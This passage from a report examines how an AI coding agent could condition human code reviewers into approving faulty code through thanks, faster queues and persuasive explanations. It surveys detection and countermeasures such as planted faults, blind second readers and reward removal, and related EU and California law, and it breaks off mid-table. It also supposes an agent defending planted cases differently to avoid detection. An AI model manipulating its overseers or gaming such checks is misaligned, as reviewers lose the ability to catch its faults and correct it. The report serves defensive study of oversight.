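The manager could ask her whether she feels pressured, but people often don't notice when something is influencing them. In the online shopping experiments from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3% of people who talked to a covertly persuasive AI reported any bias. Most people kept the book they had chosen even after learning about the persuasion, though some may have just liked it. An abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about social issues with a biased autocomplete tool. The views of those who used the tool moved towards its position,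 and most were unaware of the bias and its effect on them.

The AI may also influence only a few people, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did when it singled out gullible users. The average for a whole department could then look normal.

### Testing the AI on volunteers

Researchers can measure people's opinions before and after they talk to an AI, rather than rely on their impressions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person rated an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100.

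About a third of them then chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The rest read static information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated the opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

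The table covers people who started out neutral or already leaned the way the AI or the cards were pushing. It shows how many moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |

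The models had the most influence in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other investment, 65% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate and 62% after talking to the other model, compared with 35% of people who read the cards. People who had talked to either model were also more willing to stake bonus money on their choice. On public policy, these people were more willing to sign a petition, but the effect on donations was not statistically clear.

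The health results show why testing an AI without a comparison group would be misleading. Half of the people who discussed supplements with the hidden-goal model came to favour their first choice much more strongly, a larger share than in finance. But the cards had this effect on even more people, perhaps because the health cards were written as reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. The cards were one-sided in all three domains, so the study measures how much a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, and the models' full influence could be larger.

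Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the hidden-goal model. Yet the two models were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor way to measure influence. People also changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

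The count would probably be zero in the reviewer's case, because the eight tactics include guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency, but not sincere-sounding thanks or a shorter queue. Measuring people's decisions would work better. Before buying the agent, the company could have volunteers review code with it, and might discover that it can talk people into approving faults in a single sitting. The volunteers would have to resemble the company's reviewers, because Indian participants in the study responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

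A single sitting would still miss leniency that takes months to develop. King (2026) also cautions that lab behaviour doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study. The company has released its test materials, so other researchers could build a longer version.

### Looking for drift in a person's choices

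An auditor could instead study decisions that people have already made at work. George and colleagues proposed such an audit at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The audit looks for signs that a reward schedule has changed how a person responds to the results of their choices.

The audit uses very small neural networks, an approach that Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, developed to predict what a person or animal will choose next. Networks with only a few units are small enough for researchers to work out what they have learned. When there are two options, the log odds express the network's current preference as a single number:

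L = log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B)

When L is zero, both options are equally likely, and when it is positive, A is more likely. Each result moves L up or down. If the same result kept occurring, L could reach a value where it stopped moving, called a fixed point.

Suppose a player in the button game keeps pressing A and never gets a reward. George and colleagues found a fixed point of −0.24 for this case in ordinary play, and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If positive numbers favour A, as in the formula above, the chance of pressing A again would settle at about 44% in ordinary play and 75% under steering.

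George and colleagues found no reliable change in how people responded to receiving a reward. The adversary seems to have made people more willing to keep choosing a button that gave no reward. This fits the tactics of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which rewarded the target often at first and then less often. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare shape also changed sign.

The auditor would fit a network to each person's choices and flag anyone whose fixed point lay outside the normal range. George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before steering predicted how strongly it would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the buttons. A company could use this information to identify and protect vulnerable reviewers, though an agent with access to the same records could also identify them.

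People may be less predictable than the correlation suggests. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, random error in that value would produce a negative correlation by itself, because someone whose starting value was measured too low by chance would tend to show a larger rise later.

The two laboratory tasks are also very different from code review. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before their networks outperformed simpler models. In one task, they needed only about 350 when they first trained a larger network on data from all the subjects. A reviewer who made 40 decisions a day would produce 500 in under three weeks, but her standards could change in that time.

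A more serious problem is that the game offers the same two buttons on every turn, while every piece of code is different. The network would need a measure of how suspicious each submission looked, or it could mistake better code for a more lenient reviewer. It would also need a record of every thank-you, form and delay. And the auditor would have to know how lenient reviewers normally are. If all the reviewers had worked with the agent for a year, their shared leniency would look normal.

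False alarms would be common too. Suppose the company has 200 reviewers, the agent has steered four of them, and the audit flags all four along with 5% of the others. The auditor would have about 14 people to investigate, ten of whom had not been steered.

George and colleagues suggest that the audit could detect steering before its effects on behaviour become visible. But the network uses only people's choices, so those choices must already have changed, though perhaps too subtly for a simple count to show. At best, the audit might detect a change in how the reviewer responds to bad outcomes before her approval rate looked odd. It would probably miss the change if everyone else's responses had shifted in the same way.

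A simpler check would be to examine the rewards instead of the person. If the company found in the log that the agent had given thanks after 190 of 200 approvals but only 2 of 40 rejections, it would know that the agent was favouring approval. It wouldn't know whether this had changed any decisions, and it could miss rewards that nobody thought to record, such as a friendlier tone.

### Warning people during the conversation

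People might be able to resist influence if something pointed it out as it happened. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, a chat interface that labels manipulative replies. In their experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. For example, the AI might encourage risky decisions when someone asked about managing money.

About half of the participants used DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and an explanation of the hidden aim it might serve.

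People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. However, some people may have reported less change because the interface made it obvious what the researchers were studying. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs. The warnings lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice.

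The researchers made the AI write down its planned tactic and hidden aim before each reply, and DISARM's interface read that plan. A real product would not have this advantage, and an agent that had merely picked up a habit of thanking people for approvals might have no plan to read. The researchers also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its agreement with two human judges was 0.11 at best, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

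General warnings have been less effective than DISARM's specific ones. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label. When the researchers also disclosed which position the chatbot would argue for and how it had been told to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

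Warnings about flattery seem less effective, even when they describe the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some of them saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood, and the warning had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. It may have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

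A useful warning for the code reviewer might be that the agent thanks her after approvals but never after rejections, which is much more specific than a warning that AI can flatter people. She might still decide that the thanks were insincere and keep approving as before. DISARM also assesses each reply separately, so it could miss a pattern that appears only over several weeks of ordinary politeness. Its running summary of the conversation could perhaps be adapted to count rewards after each kind of decision.

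### Withholding the rewards from a random group

The company could randomly divide its reviewers into two groups and give only one of them the agent's thanks, the productivity scores and the faster route to the next task. The other group would see the same plain confirmation and wait the same time whether they approved or rejected the code. If the rewarded group let more faults through, the rewards would be the likely cause, because better code or growing experience should affect both groups about equally.

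The agent must not know which group a reviewer is in, because it might treat the groups differently. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never sent group assignments to the server that ran their chatbot, and only the survey page around the conversation differed between groups. The company could similarly let the agent thank every reviewer and have the review screen hide the thanks from one group.

The number of faulty submissions each group would need to review depends on the size of the effect and how widely it is spread. The table shows the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that reviewers without rewards catch 84% of faults, as the reviewer did with her neutral criterion. It also assumes that each decision is independent, so differences between reviewers would make the real numbers higher.

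| Effect of the rewards | Faults caught by the rewarded group | Faulty submissions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes much more lenient | 50% | About 26 |
| Everyone becomes slightly more lenient | 80% | About 1,440 |
| One reviewer in 50 becomes much more lenient | 83.3% | About 46,000 |

If 20 in every 1,000 submissions are faulty, each group would need to review about 1,300 submissions to reveal the large effect on everyone, but 72,000 to reveal the slight one. The experiment could therefore catch widespread leniency fairly quickly but miss the early stages of a slow drift, and it would almost certainly miss an agent that steered one reviewer in 50. The company could look for individuals who let unusually many faults through, but each reviewer sees so few faults that bad luck would be hard to rule out. The company would also need to know which submissions were faulty,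 and might have to plant some itself.

The two groups would still read the same code and the same arguments for it, so comparing them wouldn't reveal any influence from those arguments. A third group could review the code without the agent's messages. If that group caught more faults than the group that saw the messages but got no rewards, the messages would be contributing to the missed faults.

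The experiment should begin before reviewers get used to the rewards. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranked feed changed some political views, but turning it off did not change them back. Reviewers who had spent a year with the agent's rewards might also stay lenient after losing them. They would then perform as badly as reviewers who kept the rewards, and the company could wrongly conclude that the rewards had never affected anyone. The company would get a clearer answer by assigning newly hired reviewers to groups on their first day.

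## What keeps an overseer's judgement independent?

An overseer's judgement is more likely to stay independent if the AI under review can't reward her, if she commits to a verdict before reading the AI's case, and if other people judge some of the same work without knowing what she decided. Changing the AI's training may help too, but the code reviewer's employer may have little say in that. The employer does control what her screen shows, how she is paid and who else looks at the code. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from studies of people who read mammograms or search luggage, and very little from studies of people who oversee AI.

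### Taking the rewards away

The software company could give every reviewer a plain screen that shows no thanks or productivity score and presents approvals and rejections the same way. It could also ask reviewers for a two-sentence reason whether they approve or reject.

Making it as easy to reject an AI's work as to approve it may matter more than removing the AI's thanks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Code review involves some unavoidable extra work, because somebody has to check the new version of rejected code. The company could send that version to a different reviewer, so that rejecting code doesn't lengthen the first reviewer's queue.

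She still needs feedback, but it should come later, from someone who knows whether the code worked. Feedback after every item makes people less ready to flag rare targets (see the earlier discussion of green ticks). Caruso and colleagues found no such effect from summaries after a block of items, though that comparison rests on six estimates from one publication. They also cite research in which delayed feedback disrupted unconscious learning but not deliberate learning. If that holds for code review, a monthly list of the faults she missed could teach her what to look for without conditioning her to approve.

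A list of failures would have its own bias. It would include faulty code that the overseer approved and that later broke, but not sound code that she rejected, because rejected code never runs and nobody discovers the mistake. If she hears only about code she wrongly approved, she might start rejecting too much. Someone would therefore have to re-examine a sample of her rejections as well.

No known study has stopped an AI from rewarding its overseers and then counted the problems they caught. The argument for removing these rewards is that rewards in general change behaviour and that removing these has little downside.

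### Verdict first, then the AI's case

The agent can also influence the reviewer through its explanations. To limit this, the company could have her read the code and record a verdict before she sees the agent's explanation. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for design features like this, which make people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds of forcing in an experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. One version showed the AI's suggestion only after people had answered, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they asked. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

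| | No AI | AI suggestion with an explanation | AI suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it didn't lower their overall accuracy. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. The people who trusted and liked the system most also tended to do worst on those questions.

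Experts can give a correct answer and then abandon it after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all cases, but the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong, because it was right in many of the 560.

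Forcing doesn't always keep people's judgement independent. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered them. A separate monitoring program that warned people at the right moment cut the rate at which they followed the steering from 72% to 54%. When the program also required a written response to each warning, the rate was 63%, not clearly different from either 72% or 54%. With roughly 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the written responses made things worse, but it gives no reason to require them.

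The experiment closest to overseeing an AI is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks before deciding whether to accept its drafts. Asking people to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question reduced overreliance less, and asking both may be worse than asking one. The code reviewer could get a single question about the code's assumptions, such as whether it only works if every customer has a postcode.

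Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can make people less accurate when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they saw it after forming their own. The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so they had good reason to defer to it. The code reviewer has less reason to defer, because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes and the reviewer's agent is defending its own work.

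Keeping both verdicts would also show the company how often the agent's explanation turns a rejection into an approval. It wouldn't reveal leniency the reviewer had already picked up from months of thanks, because that leniency would affect her first verdict too.

### Pay that doesn't depend on agreeing

If the reviewer's promotion depends on how many items she clears, the company rewards approval even if the agent doesn't. An accuracy bonus would hardly be better, because someone who approved everything would earn the most. A sensible bonus would weigh each missed fault and false alarm by the harm it does.

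The nearest evidence on pay comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When money depended on their answers, people asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more. In one experiment with 853 people, those with neither advice nor money at stake declined to judge 35% of the time. Those who received AI advice declined 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it, so money restored little of people's willingness to admit that they didn't know. The reviewer might need a "not sure" button that passes the code to a colleague and doesn't count against her. No known study has tested how pay for speed or the hope of promotion affects people overseeing AI.

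### Second readers who don't know the first verdict

Breast screening programmes in Europe commonly have two people read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither radiologist knew the other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and recalled 2,312 women who turned out not to have cancer. The second readers found 82 more cancers (13% more) and caused another 530 false alarms (23% more), with about 1,200 extra readings for each extra cancer found.

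The effect of the blinding itself is less clear. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Among women at their first screening, if the first reader had recalled a woman for tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. But when the first reader had found nothing, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way.

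This is a problem for the software company, which mainly wants to stop one approval from encouraging another. An all-clear may have little influence because readers expect one for about 95% of images, and approvals may be just as expected in code review. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in how many cancers were detected with and without blinding, and the centres that used it may have differed in other ways. They cite a Dutch study with a clearer result, in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without. Blinding takes little effort, so it still seems worth doing, but the software has to enforce it. Reporting systems in the UK let second readers unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

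The second code reviewer also needs to be someone the agent has not rewarded. If the agent has thanked both reviewers for every approval over the past year, they may be lenient in the same way even if they never see each other's verdicts.

Rotating reviewers could limit how long each one is exposed to the same agent. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used each player's record to time its rewards, and an agent whose reviewer changed every few weeks would have a shorter record to use. But moving reviewers between copies of the same agent would achieve little if every copy thanks people for approving. Reviewers would get more of a break from the agent's influence if they moved to code written by people or by another developer's agent. They would lose some familiarity with the code at each move, and no known study has tested whether rotation protects people from steering.

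### Planting faults on purpose

Airports have a similar problem with rare targets, since a security officer may never see a real bomb. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The system notifies officers when they have found a planted image. At many airports, officers who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

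Planting faulty submissions makes faults less rare and gives the employer cases where it knows the answer. Suppose the software company adds 50 faulty submissions to the reviewer's usual 1,000, of which 20 are faulty. The share of faulty code rises from 2% to almost 7%. She would catch about 42 of the 50 with a neutral criterion, but only about 25 after rewards raised her criterion. Her manager would see that drop in a single batch, even as her accuracy on ordinary code rose. Fifty cases are too few to reveal a small drop, such as from 84% to 80%.

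Planted cases can also improve people's performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen, with extra trials mixed in that always contained a target. In one experiment, the extra trials raised the share of targets found in ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%, and students took about 5% longer to decide that a screen had no target. The extra trials helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Feedback helped students find the type of target that the researchers planted less often. Immediate feedback should be safer on planted cases than in ordinary work, because every planted case contains a fault, so the feedback never confirms that there was nothing to find.

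The benefit didn't extend to types of target that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at whatever resembled the planted targets. It showed no change in how much evidence they needed before reporting a target. This matters for the code reviewer, because the agent's rewards are supposed to have raised that threshold. However, Caruso and colleagues describe earlier work in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report them. Planted faults may therefore counteract the agent's rewards, but the company can rely on them more to measure the problem than to fix it.

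The measurement fails if people can recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, but if they had caught all of the unrealistic ones, they would have caught only 82% of the rest. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of planting instead of weapons.

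Of the images showing weapons inside bags, 8% were rated unrealistic, compared with 65% of those showing weapons among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, but still planting some threats in trays so that screeners keep checking trays. The software company should likewise plant faults in all kinds of code and base them on real past failures.

An agent could also give the planted cases away. Because it can distinguish its own submissions from planted ones, it might defend planted code less fluently or stop steering the overseer when a planted case appeared. To reduce this risk, the company could have a separate copy of the agent write the faulty code and its accompanying message. The company would also need software that removes every planted fault after the verdict, so that none reaches customers.

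Anthropic's coding study planted one dangerous command in each session to measure how vigilant people were when overseeing an AI. The study was not designed to improve their vigilance.

### Could another AI do the second reading?

AI judges can be steered too, although they wouldn't get tired and Anthropic's automated checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated Dezfouli's button game with language models, which chose between two planets in search of gold coins. The researchers trained a separate adversary for each model, again with 25 rewards per option.

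| Model | Chose the target option without the adversary | Chose it with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

People chose the target about 70% of the time against their adversary. Three of the four models were much easier to steer because they settled on an option early and rarely switched, even after many unrewarded choices. The ranking changed in the trust game, where GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that the adversary playing for its own profit earned less than they did, while GPT-3.5 lost more to it than people had.

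Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people in a game about choosing baskets of partly hidden prizes. People accepted a default basket 88% of the time, and several models accepted it every time. The default tended to be a good basket, so accepting it was often reasonable. The models' response to randomly suggested baskets is more worrying, because many models took a suggestion made after an initial choice 42–77% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

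The strongest reasoning models, such as o3 and GPT-5, were about as easy to influence as people. But with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. More reasoning lowered that rate, at roughly 30 to 100 times the cost. A company that limited its checker's reasoning to keep up with a fast coding agent could make the checker easier to influence.

These models are all old now, and neither game involved finding faults, but the results are still a reason to test any AI judge before relying on it. They also suggest having the judge start each review with no memory of earlier ones, which a human reviewer can't do. In Zhang's game, the adversary had an effect only because each prompt included the model's earlier choices and payouts.

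Wiping the AI reader's memory wouldn't protect it from influence within a single submission. In Google DeepMind's loan experiment, a model learned to sway a copy of itself through the tone of its summaries. The AI reader should therefore see the code without the agent's messages. It should preferably come from a different developer, so that it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. If the company trained the agent on the AI reader's verdicts, the agent would have an incentive to influence the AI reader instead. The AI reader would also need to be tested with its own planted faults, and people would still have to check some of its approvals.

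### What the package would cost

The table shows the results of a second reading for the usual 1,000 submissions, 20 of them faulty. An independent reviewer uses the neutral criterion, and a steered reviewer uses the raised one. The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Who reviews | Faults caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steered reviewer | 10 | 22 | 1,000 |
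| One independent reviewer | 16.8 | 156 | 1,000 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject | 19.5 | 286 | 2,000 |
| Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | 18.6 | 66 | About 2,270 |
| The same arrangement with three steered reviewers | 10 | 1 | About 2,050 |

Letting either reviewer reject the code catches the most faults but nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding a third reviewer removes most of those false alarms, but about one more fault gets through. Three steered reviewers catch no more faults than one steered reviewer does, so the company would pay for twice as many readings and gain nothing unless it also dealt with the rewards that steer them.

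Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. In Coolen's data, the first readers missed about 250 of the cancers that were eventually detected. If the second readers had been equally good and had made unrelated mistakes, they would have found about 178 of these, but they found 82. Some of the cancers that both readers missed may not have been visible yet. The company should therefore expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

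One reviewer who spends ten minutes on each submission needs 167 hours to read 1,000. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, need about 380 hours, and adding 50 planted faults brings the total to roughly 400. Giving a second reading only to security-sensitive code and a random tenth of the rest would take less time. Recording a verdict first and answering one question about assumptions would add a little time to each review.

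Only the question about assumptions has been tested on people checking an AI's proposed work, and that work was writing. The experiments on deciding first and on paying for accuracy studied people taking an AI's advice. This is close to oversight, but the AI usually had nothing to gain. Blind second reading comes from hospitals, and planted cases come from airports and laboratories. Rotation and the removal of rewards have not been tested directly. The company would do well to plant the faults first, because the share the reviewer catches would show whether any of the other changes had helped.

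## What do laws say about manipulative rewards and independent oversight?

No known law specifically bans an AI from rewarding the people who oversee it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its ban on manipulation applies only when significant harm is likely, and its human oversight requirement does not apply until December 2027. Most other rules on manipulative design protect children, consumers or people who use chatbots for companionship, and the code reviewer at work is none of these.

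### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret the ban. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

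| Condition | Does the reviewer's case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Possibly, if the thanks and delays push her towards approval |
| The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable |
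| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | It depends on the code |

The ban does not require anyone to have planned the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback, so the ban could cover an agent that learned to manipulate through approval training. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the developer has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. A developer that never checked how its agent affects reviewers would find it harder to rely on that exception.

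The third condition is the hardest to apply. In the worked example, rewards make the reviewer miss many more faults, but her sensitivity stays the same, so the developer could argue that she is as able to make an informed decision as before. But according to the Commission, making an informed decision includes knowing how the AI might affect your behaviour, which the reviewer doesn't know.

Regulators would also need to show a plausible causal link between the rewards and a reviewer's decisions, judged partly by existing scientific knowledge. Since no known study shows an AI conditioning its overseers, they would have little research to cite. An experiment that withheld the rewards from a random group of reviewers would be much better evidence.

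The harm can fall on people other than the reviewer, which avoids the problem with definitions of manipulation that count only harm to the target. A flaw that emptied customers' bank accounts could be harmful enough to qualify, but a misaligned button could not. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised, which would matter if an agent steered only a few susceptible reviewers.

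A companion ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that offers children digital rewards and virtual praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, and a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively. So the Commission already accepts that an AI can exploit people by rewarding them, but being a code reviewer doesn't put someone in a protected group.

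The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The ban may therefore not protect people who rate answers during training, even though their ratings shape the product. It does apply once the product is on the market. Under the guidelines, a system that stops its bad behaviour during evaluation and resumes it afterwards may be engaging in prohibited deception if this is likely to cause significant harm.

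### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring, and some safety components of regulated products. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand the systems' limits, monitor them, notice when something goes wrong and remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

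The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. The amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

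A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without complying with the duty, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending law also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

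An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. An AI that scored the reviewer's productivity might, because the list of high-risk uses covers employment. Article 14 would then apply to the people overseeing the scoring system, not to the reviewer's oversight of the coding agent.

Even where Article 14 applies, making overseers aware of automation bias doesn't address rewards. An overseer who knows she tends to trust the machine too much can still prefer the decision that saves her from filling in a form. Awareness may not be enough to counter automation bias either, since warning labels on flattering chatbots achieved little.

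*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also finds that a duty to enable awareness of this bias would be hard to enforce. Employers often control the context, including how many items a reviewer must clear in a day and whether rejections count against her. Article 26 gives employers that use high-risk systems their own oversight duties, but the Act has no specific rule against paying overseers for approvals.

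### Can a required human give false comfort?

After reviewing 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, the researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. He argued that people often can't do the checking the policies expect, yet their presence makes a faulty system look safe and lets its makers and users avoid responsibility. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

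In Anthropic's coding study, most testers let through a dangerous command they could have refused. A company that relied on their approval would have had very little protection, even with a human in the loop.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that human oversight is only one of several safeguards. The Commission's guidelines list it alongside risk management, data governance and transparency, and the Act requires all four for high-risk systems. If people oversee AI badly, they may need better working conditions and tools. Removing them could leave nobody with the authority to stop a system when the other safeguards fail.

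Both sides could accept a duty to measure how well oversight works. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Airports measure how well their screeners detect weapons by planting images of weapons in baggage scans. A similar test for people who oversee AI would answer much of Green's objection, because a company could no longer cite a reviewer as a safeguard without knowing what share of errors the reviewer catches.

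### Rules on addictive design

In the EU, the Digital Services Act bans "dark patterns" on online platforms, meaning interfaces that mislead or coerce users into actions they may not intend. It also requires platforms to disclose how they recommend content and to protect minors, and the largest ones must assess and reduce the risks their design creates. A form that appears only when someone rejects code looks a lot like a dark pattern, but the ban doesn't cover a company's internal review tool because it is not an online platform. EU consumer law also bans unfair and aggressive practices, without requiring significant harm, but it protects people only as consumers.

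According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California's law on addictive feeds covers feeds that select posts using information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions. A feed that rewarded people for outrage without using any such information would not count as addictive under this law.

California came closer to regulating reward schedules directly with SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. An early version required operators to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In a later analysis, the Legislature used Skinner's language and called this a "variable reinforcement schedule". A coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill.

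The bill's history on CalMatters shows that legislators replaced the clause about rewards with a duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final law requires that disclosure, safeguards around suicide, extra protection for minors and annual reports, and makes violators liable in civil court, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). New York had passed a law with similar transparency and safety provisions earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

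### What a ban on unpredictable rewards would miss

Even if the clause had survived and applied to workplace tools, it would have given poor protection against steering. RaCaS, the program that won the Choice Engineering Competition, rewarded the target option in a regular pattern. Its rewards were arguably "inconsistent", because the number of presses per reward changed a few times during the game. It would be much harder to argue this about an agent that thanked the reviewer after every approval.

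| What the agent does | Would the draft clause cover it? | Does it favour approval? |
|---|---|---|
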